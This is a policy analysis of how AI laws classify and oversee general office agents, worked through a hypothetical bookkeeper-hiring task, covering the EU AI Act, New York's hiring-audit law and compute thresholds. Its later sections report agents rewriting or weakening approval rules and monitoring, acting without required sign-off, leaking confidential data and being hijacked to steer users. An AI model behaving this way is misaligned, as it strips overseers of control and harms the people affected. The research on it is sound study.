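The study is now mostly of historical interest. It relied on competing drafts of the Act, and most of the systems came from industry, according to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*. It also recorded one group's doubts and did not test whether separate groups would agree. There was a hint that they would not, as appliedAI expected companies to treat doubtful systems as high-risk to be safe, while its discussions with EU institutions suggested that most of these systems could turn out to be low-risk.

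The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a follow-up on the final Act, covers 628 German start-ups. Five language models classified each product by majority vote, and two reviewers checked the label. They could not classify 69 start-ups because the public descriptions lacked detail or the risk class depended on how customers would use the product. Of the other 559, 25.4% had at least one high-risk product.

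The models' label matched the final one in 89.6% of the 559 cases, or about 80% if the 69 unresolved start-ups count as mismatches. Nearly all the corrections removed a high-risk label. The models marked 197 start-ups as high-risk, and the reviewers kept 142 of them. The reviewers saw the models' answers first, so people who classified the start-ups without seeing them would probably have agreed less. Nobody applied the filter, which is the hardest part of the classification.

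The institute also found that small differences in method could change a system's risk class. Software that plans shifts from predicted customer numbers may be low-risk, but it can easily become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. A general agent told to plan next week's shifts could choose either method.

Direct tests of agreement between people are rare and small. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) reports how five experts classified two open-source systems, a hiring tool and a segmentation tool. All five considered the hiring tool high-risk. For the segmentation tool, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. Two of them commented that the documentation did not support the rule on biometric categorisation that decided the class. Two systems are too few to give a rate of agreement, but the result fits the 2023 pattern,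 in which hiring was clear and other uses were less so.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied 78 employees of one large company who classified their own AI systems with an online questionnaire. In the first phase, with 11 people, only half of those who answered a later survey felt confident using the tool without help. People whose systems had a broad range of functions often struggled, and the same may be true for office agents, whose range is about as broad as software can have. Several participants also considered possible misuse when the questions were about intended use, which often led them to the wrong class. The researchers measured difficulty and confidence but did not compare two people's answers about the same system.

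### A disputed answer about the filter

Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 questions about the Act to eight AI assistants. The best assistant answered about 90% fully correctly, judged against an answer key written by experts. The assistants did worst on the filter. One question was whether a system that only structures or deduplicates information for a listed use is high-risk. The experts wanted a clear "no", but the assistants tended to reply "not necessarily" and failed 45 of 48 gradings.

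The assistants probably had the better answer, since the rule on profiling can keep even such a system high-risk. Virgolin and colleagues accept that these failures may partly reflect the annotator's preference for decisive replies. If specialists can leave the profiling rule out of an answer key, a small software company can make the same mistake when classifying its own product, and it has a financial reason to do so.

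### New York City's hiring law

The best evidence on avoidance comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses covered software must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants. The law covers only hiring and promotion. Under the city's rules, it applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a person's judgement.

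For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to search employers' websites as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, since some may have used no such software or sent their notices by email. More importantly, each employer decides for itself whether its software meets the test, and outsiders can't see how much weight a manager gives to a score. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because nobody can tell a law-abiding employer from one that ignores the law. Of 26 firms that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two employers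 could run the same model on the same CVs and have different legal duties, depending on how they describe their internal process.

Employers also had a reason to decide that the law didn't cover them. As a rule of thumb, US regulators expect each group's selection rate to be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An audit showing a lower ratio is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below four-fifths, but auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market do. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. At least one company instead stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

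Employers have published more audits since then. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 that were public by early November 2024. They searched more widely than the students did, so the difference between the two totals doesn't measure how fast publication grew.

### The comptroller's audit

In December 2025 New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on the city agency that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the agency. One caller was told to send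 the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The gap between one problem and 17 is also evidence about how well reviewers agree, since two public bodies checked the same companies against the same law. Part of the gap reflects poor work by the agency, which had not followed its own review procedure. But careful lawyers disagree too. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six legal experts judged whether excerpts from technical documentation complied with the EU AI Act, with three reading each excerpt. Their agreement was 0.651, which the researchers call moderate, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Both comparisons concern compliance, so they show that people can disagree even after accepting that a law applies.

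The city agency fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the comptroller had found. Enforcement may be getting tougher anyway. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) expects a more aggressive approach across the agency's work under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

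More staff will help the agency find employers that ignore the law, but not employers whose software falls outside the three situations. Fisher Phillips notes that the law does not cover employers as long as human managers play the predominant role. It describes state bills that would close this loophole and let applicants sue both the employer and the software's developer.

Nobody in New York disputed that hiring was on the list. Employers avoided the law through its test of how much the software contributes to a decision, so the city's experience is better evidence about that kind of test than about lists in general. California's test can be avoided in a similar way, while Colorado's lower threshold is much harder to avoid. In the EU, having a human reviewer does not take a system off the list.

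### Approval at every step

An agent makes the New York trigger easier to avoid. An employer with an ordinary ranking tool has to change how its managers work before it can plausibly claim that they make the decisions. The bookkeeper firm's owner only has to change a setting so that the agent asks for permission before each of its eight steps. At ten seconds per approval, this takes 80 seconds, while reading all 140 applications would take nearly 12 hours. The approvals would give the firm a record of a human decision at every stage, and the agent could draft the reasons for the owner to sign.

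Under New York's rules, the owner could claim that the ranking was one criterion among several and that their own judgement counted for more. If the owner had read nothing, the firm would be relying on the ranking alone and the law would apply, but the city would have to prove this.

California and Britain deal with this better, because neither counts just clicking "approve" as human involvement. In the EU, a company would be more likely to use such approvals to argue that its system is exempt. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the draft guidelines treat human involvement as a possible sign that an exemption applies, but not an automatic one. An agent's provider could then argue that its product only prepares decisions for the owner. That argument would fail for ranking applicants, since ranking involves profiling and the Commission counts linked parts of a system as one. It has a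 better chance for a step that evaluates nobody, such as filling in a standard contract.

An agent's log can also show that human review was a sham. If the owner approved 135 rejections in ten seconds, nobody read the applications. But a regulator has to ask for the log first, and New York's agency has relied mainly on complaints. Those are very rare, and applicants seldom know what software rejected them.

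It is unknown how often firms would add human approvals only to escape a law. Anthropic's study of agent actions could detect signs of human involvement, but not whether the people involved had thought about an action before agreeing to it.

### Principles in British finance

Britain tested principles on a large scale in financial regulation. From 2001 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised banks, insurers and financial advisers under 11 short principles, such as a duty to treat customers fairly, and thousands of pages of rules. In the mid-2000s it decided to rely more on the principles and cut back the rules. A firm can follow every detailed rule and still cheat its customers, and supporters expected a broad duty to prevent this.

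In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008), Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, argued that a general principle can be quite precise in practice if the regulator and the firms share an understanding of it. Without that understanding, firms that fear a mistake copy each other or treat every piece of guidance as a rule, and the promised flexibility disappears. Firms will not take a principle seriously if nobody enforces it, but if the regulator punishes them for readings they could not predict, they will demand detailed rules. Principles-based regulation also needs trust between the regulator and firms before it can work, although its supporters hoped it would create that trust.

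The financial crisis damaged the reputation of the principles-based approach. Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that depended on short-term borrowing, suffered a run in September 2007, and the FSA's own review found serious failings in its supervision of the bank. In March 2009 the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". The FSA began to supervise firms more closely, and its fines rose from about £5 million in 2007 to about £89 million in 2010.

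This is weaker evidence against principles than it seems, because banks' capital requirements were already detailed and Northern Rock met them shortly before the run. Weak supervision would have undermined detailed rules as well as principles. The FSA's successor kept the principles and in 2023 added a twelfth, a duty to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers, with more than 100 pages of guidance on it. British regulators ended up with both a general standard and a great deal of detail. The EU, which started from a list, has reached a similar mix.

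A dispute over payment protection insurance is better evidence on both consistency and avoidance. Banks sold this insurance alongside loans, often to people who could never have claimed on it. In 2010 the FSA told firms to judge old complaints against the principles as well as the detailed sales rules. The banks' trade association went to court, arguing that the principles could not add to those rules. It lost in 2011, and firms eventually paid customers about £38 billion. Firms therefore could not avoid the principles by following the detailed rules. But the regulator and the industry had disagreed about what the principles required, and many customers waited years for their money.

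A broad duty of fairness would deal well with nominal approvals. An owner who clicks through 135 rejections has not treated those applicants fairly, even if the log shows that a person approved each one. But the comparison with banking is limited, because the FSA could assign supervisors to a large bank, while nobody supervises hiring at a firm with 12 staff. Small employers would probably also agree less than banks on how the duty applies, given how many employers seem to have misjudged the ICO's test.

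### Staying below a compute threshold

Compute should produce the most agreement, because two engineers with the same training records can add up the same numbers. The total is still an estimate, and in its July 2025 guidelines for model providers, the European Commission accepts a 30% margin of error. A developer could honestly report 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU threshold, for a model that used 1.1 × 10^25. Outsiders have far less information, and the compute total doesn't settle the classification when the Commission designates a smaller model because of its abilities.

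A developer that wanted to avoid the American laws could stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations, just under their threshold. It could distil a stronger model into a smaller one, or use more compute when running the model, which no threshold counts. In the EU, it could also adapt another company's model, because the Commission's guidelines generally treat it as a new provider only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Splitting the business into subsidiaries would not get around California's revenue test, which counts affiliates' revenue together.

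There is no good public evidence that any developer has done these things to avoid a law. Some models use less training compute than their predecessors, but commercial reasons can explain this. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because the company was getting better returns from later stages of training. The usual test for avoidance looks for a cluster of cases just below the limit. That requires exact figures for many models, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that developers aren't avoiding the law.

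The nearest comparison is with AI chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips above set limits, including one on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second to stay below the limit. The government tightened the rules a year later. AI companies can therefore design a product around a threshold when enough money depends on it. Nvidia stood to lose all its Chinese sales of the restricted chip. A developer above a compute threshold mainly has to test, document and report, which costs little compared with training a frontier model, so avoiding those duties is probably not worth releasing a weaker product.

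The firm that hires the bookkeeper has no threshold to avoid, since none of these duties fall on it.

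## Does the harm lie in single decisions or in the chain?

Even if every company applied the triggers honestly, a list would miss harm that did not come from any listed step. A list picks out single decisions that could hurt someone, such as rejecting a job applicant. But a general agent's steps depend on one another, because the record of each step goes back into the model before the next. Data can move into a step where it doesn't belong, small errors can accumulate, and steps that look harmless can add up to a harmful act.

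### Data that moves between steps

At step 4 of the bookkeeper task, the agent checks the finalist's credit history. Suppose the report shows some missed payments and the agent decides they don't matter. At step 5 it sets the pay. The report is still in its record, so it may offer €52,000 where it would otherwise have offered €56,000, since a person who needs money is more likely to accept a lower offer. The check was lawful and the salary is within the budget, but the finalist loses €4,000 a year and has no way of knowing why.

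Gardhouse and colleagues discuss this problem as a breach of "contextual integrity", the idea that information should stay within the setting for which someone shared it. For example, a personal assistant booking a medical appointment may need to give the clinic the patient's medical history, but not their financial details. They also cite a 2025 incident in which a startup's agent disclosed confidential information about a possible company acquisition to an outsider, then sent an apology that nobody had approved.

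They consider the AI Act poorly suited to such cases. Its data rules for high-risk systems assume that a provider collects data at identifiable moments, for purposes it can state before release, but an agent collects much of its data while it works. An employer assessing data protection effects in advance has the same difficulty, because it can't list everything the agent will read. Data protection law limits the reuse of data, but those limits help only if somebody notices the reuse, and people can't tell from a salary offer which documents influenced it.

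Legal analysis can't show how often agents mishandle information, but *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring it. The study gave eleven leading models a simulated working day in jobs from 60 occupations, with other AI models playing the colleagues. The 100 tasks needed little technical skill, but the agent had to know what it was allowed to decide, promise or share. On average, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks but only 61.3% of those on discretion and fairness. Better models may not solve this, because a broad index of general ability predicted most of a model's results well (a correlation of 0.87) but predicted whether it kept information confidential much less well (0.30).

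These rates overstate failure in ordinary office work, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one model had failed during development. They also had 54 professionals do the same workdays. The average agent outscored them on everything except discretion, where it did no better. So people overstep too, but many firms limit the damage by dividing the work. The person who sets the pay, for example, doesn't have the credit file. A general agent that does all eight steps removes that division.

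### Errors that accumulate

If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in the eight steps is 7.7% (1 − 0.99^8). At 5% per step, it is 34%. A software company whose agent carried out 200 such recruitments a year could expect mistakes in about 15 of them at the lower rate and 67 at the higher.

An agent's mistakes are not independent. If it puts the wrong qualification in the job advert, it will then rank people against the wrong requirement. Mistakes also cluster on particular tasks. The best agent in the test by Barres and colleagues, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 68.2% of single runs. If its runs had been independent, it would have solved about 32% of the tasks in all three runs. It solved 50.0% in all three, because it failed some tasks repeatedly and others hardly ever. Testers can find such repeated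 failures before release if they try the right tasks.

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors build up when work passes between departments. The simulated company had 11 agents with separate roles and permissions, including a personnel specialist and three that approved requests on financial, legal and purchasing grounds. On multi-stage operational tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 78% of the stages but only 50% of the whole tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 42% of the stages and 5% of the tasks, often failing at the final message. For approvals, the best models got about 80% of single-stage cases right, but none got more than 40% of multi-stage cases.

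Agents sometimes created a new record when they couldn't find the one they were supposed to update. This recurring mistake was especially harmful because it left false information in the company's files. In the bookkeeper task, it could create two files for one applicant and lead the agent to read the wrong one at step 5.

The models in that test date from spring 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. Even so, the result complicates the advice from Singapore's regulator to split the work among several narrow agents. Narrow agents can keep the credit file from whoever sets the pay, but information can be lost at each handover, and the agents in this test often passed on too little.

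Nobody seems to have published a test of one agent on a task like the bookkeeper's, so any error rate for the whole recruitment is a guess. Yu and colleagues put personnel work and financial or legal approvals in separate parts of their benchmark. *OfficePrism* (2026) covers seven business functions but keeps each of its 420 tasks within one function, on the grounds that agents should manage single functions before being asked to work across them. According to *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), tests of agents concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment, and mostly leave out management and legal work.

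### Harmless steps that add up

An agent could have a defensible reason for every step and still exclude people. Suppose it prefers applicants without career gaps, offers interviews only in the evening and marks down finalists with short credit histories. If women pass each of these steps at 85% of the men's rate, each step alone is above the four-fifths ratio US regulators use. Over all three steps, women succeed at 61% of the men's rate (0.85^3), well below that ratio.

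*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a user can gradually lead an agent into a harmful act. In each of its 157 scenarios, an agent reads and edits files in a simulated office over up to 20 requests. The early requests are ordinary, such as summarising a policy or correcting a figure. A later one asks for something dangerous, such as removing the human approval a company requires before it releases software. The researchers judged only the files, since an agent can write a reassuring reply while making a harmful edit.

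Across nine models, the agents made the harmful change in 44.4% of 1,403 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, at 92.9%. In scenarios based on the AI Act's high-risk areas, rates ranged from 10% to 100% across models. The rate was highest, at 93.3%, in scenarios about losing control of AI, where the requested changes weakened approval rules or monitoring. Every model complied in at least 70% of these.

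The researchers ran each scenario only once per model, and several of the models were small or are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern, which is that agents complied more often with a dangerous request when it followed several harmless ones than when it came first. But every scenario behind these rates contains at least one request that is harmful by itself. The benchmark therefore shows that agents fail to stop at a bad step in the middle of a long task, not that innocent steps combine into harm. A rule that named the dangerous act, such as changing an approval requirement, could catch most of these cases.

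Gardhouse and colleagues describe a clearer case of harm that lies in the chain. An attacker takes over an agent that gives advice on money or health, and the agent steers the user over many conversations by stressing some facts and leaving out others. A filter that checks one message at a time would find nothing to block. The argument is plausible, but they don't measure how often this happens.

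### The decision at the end of the chain

Most of these harms still reach a person through one decision of a kind that existing law covers. The lower salary is a pay decision, which the EU, Colorado and California lists all include. The mistaken ranking and the accumulated disadvantage for women both end in a rejection. US discrimination law has long applied to both the whole chain and its individual steps. Regulators compare the overall results of a hiring process, and in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) the Supreme Court held that a fair overall result does not excuse a discriminatory test within the process.

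Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, take a similar view of the AI Act. They argue that an agent's risks depend on where people use it, so these risks do not generally differ in substance from those of other AI systems. In their view, autonomy mainly means that companies need stronger evidence before anyone should trust the system.

This is convincing as an account of when duties should apply, but less helpful on what they should contain. A person reviewing the €52,000 offer sees a normal salary for a bookkeeper, and can correct it only if they learn that the credit report was in the agent's record when it chose the figure.

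A few harms also involve no decision about the person they affect. When the agent answers the rejected applicant's complaint at step 8, it might explain that the firm preferred the other finalist despite some missed payments, which would reveal the new bookkeeper's finances to a stranger. None of the lists would cover this, although data protection law would. The European think tank interface notes in a policy brief that some harms from agents are systemic and observable only over time or at scale, which makes them hard for any one victim to prove.

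### Approval levels and acts an agent may not do

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) proposes that developers write down what an agent may do and how much oversight applies. Under such a policy, an agent might sort files alone, ask before sending a job offer and leave dismissals to a person.

Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" for authority, meant mainly for the people and software that deal with the agent. A firm would choose a standard grade of authority in advance, and the agent would show it as a colour to humans and as a digital certificate to other software. Promises beyond that grade would not bind the firm. They apply this to Air Canada's chatbot, which could have shown customers that it could sell ordinary tickets but not grant rebates. That would have protected the airline, but the passenger would have lost the money. In the bookkeeper task, the rejected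 applicant would at least learn before accepting the agent's settlement offer that it was not binding.

They also want a statutory list of transactions that agents may not conclude, or may conclude only with extra safeguards. Their examples are selling a company's core assets, changing its corporate structure and making commitments above a set value, such as €1 million. German law already sets such limits for people, since a general commercial agent cannot sell the owner's whole business. The bookkeeper task involves nothing close to these examples. To protect individuals, the list would have to include acts such as dismissing an employee or settling a discrimination claim. Like Annex III, it would then depend on legislators to choose the entries, and they could leave some out. But it would apply whatever uses the provider advertised, so a company could not avoid it by excluding uses in its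 terms.

An agent could get around such limits by delegating the work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that under common law, human agents may not delegate their authority without permission, except for purely routine acts. This rule doesn't cover AI agents, because they are not agents in the legal sense. Yet they can create sub-agents faster than anyone could review them. The proposed remedy is to give each sub-agent no more permissions than the agent that created it, and to log its actions where the responsible person can see them.

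The bookkeeper's firm should also enforce its approvals through settings that the agent cannot change. In one of the workdays that Barres and colleagues set up, the agent was a television programming director who needed the sales manager's agreement before offering an advertiser a new slot. The agent could have learned this from its files, but in two of three runs it made the offer without that agreement. In *Boiling the Frog*, agents rewrote approval rules that they had permission to edit.

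### Records of the whole task

A single record of all eight steps would let a reviewer trace the pay offer back to the credit report. Hacker and Holweg doubt that high-risk agents can log everything, because it would be technically difficult and use enormous amounts of storage and energy. The storage objection looks weak for office work, since 140 applications at 200 kilobytes each take up 28 megabytes.

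Making the record usable is harder. The owner won't read thousands of lines, so the software would have to show which documents the agent had available for each decision. Even that wouldn't prove the credit report changed the offer, only that it could have. The log would also contain personal data about 139 people who didn't get the job. Data protection law doesn't let the firm keep this data longer than it needs to, but if the firm deletes it early, it may have no record left when someone complains.

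### Changing the agent's class during a task

An agent could also move to stricter rules when it enters a listed domain. Nannini and colleagues give an example of when this could happen. A customer service agent that handles refunds is normally subject to only light duties under the AI Act, but it becomes high-risk if a company integrates it into decisions on credit or insurance. In principle, software could detect that change and turn on stricter controls before the agent's next action.

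Under the AI Act, a customer that recruits with a general agent can become its provider, but this rule is little use halfway through a task, when there is no time to meet a provider's duties. Switching to strict rules during the task would work only if the software company had built and assessed a hiring mode before release, and it would also need a rule for when that mode ends. If the agent left hiring mode as soon as the bookkeeper signed, the credit report would still be in its record when it considered the salary advance, so the strict rules should last as long as the agent keeps the data.

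An agent that moves from one listed domain to another can also bring new duties. The AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, but not to private employers that only recruit. If the salary advance counts as credit, the bookkeeper's firm may have needed such an assessment before it started using the agent, although nobody expected the agent to lend money.

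### Approvals in the bookkeeper task

The table applies approval levels to the eight steps. It assumes that the agent interviews 15 of the 140 applicants and that the owner needs five minutes to read each application and ten for each interview record. The other times are rough guesses.

| Step | The agent does alone | The owner decides | Decisions | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advert | Drafts the text | Text and audience | 1 | 10 |
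| 2. Ranking | Scores the applications | Who goes forward | 140 | 700 |
| 3. Interviews | Interviews 15 people | Who is on the shortlist | 15 | 150 |
| 4. Credit check | Orders the report | Whether anything in it matters | 1 | 10 |
| 5. Offer | Suggests a salary without access to the report | Whom to hire and at what pay | 1 | 30 |
| 6. Salary advance | Checks the house rule | Whether to grant it | 1 | 5 |
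| 7. Contract | Drafts it | Whether to sign | 1 | 20 |
| 8. Complaint | Drafts a reply | Whether to settle, and for how much | 1 | 60 |
| Total | | | 161 | 985 |

The owner makes 161 decisions in about 16 and a half hours. Most of that time goes to reading applications, which the owner bought the agent to avoid. As a compromise, the owner could let the agent reject people and review only the rejections that applicants contest. If one in ten of the 125 people rejected at step 2 contested the decision, the owner would make about 34 decisions in just under six hours. But this relies on applicants knowing that they can object, and the job may be gone by the time they do.

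The full version would reduce errors. If the owner caught four out of five mistakes, a 1% error rate would fall to 0.2% per step, and the chance of at least one mistake over the task would drop from 7.7% to 1.6%. An owner who got tired after the fiftieth application would catch fewer. The access limit at step 5, not the approvals, keeps the credit report out of the pay suggestion. But the owner has still seen the report and could make the same low offer.

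Approvals help least when harmless-looking steps add up to harm, because the owner also judges the steps one at a time. To detect that harm, someone would have to compare applicants with shortlisted candidates across many customers, since one firm can learn very little from a shortlist of five.

Better software could replace some of the human work. *STAGE* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a framework from the bank BMO that fixes the order of steps in code and stores facts outside the model. The framework raised the share of tasks that the same models completed in all three attempts by 7.5 to 66 percentage points over a baseline set-up. The tests included two of the bank's own workflows, on payment disputes and faked payslips. But someone has to know the procedure in advance, and a general agent's customers may ask for tasks that no one has planned for.

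A software company could write one hiring procedure for all its customers that blocks access to the credit report after step 4. But offering that procedure would make its agent high-risk in the EU, while a competitor that built no such safeguard and properly excluded hiring would have no high-risk duties.
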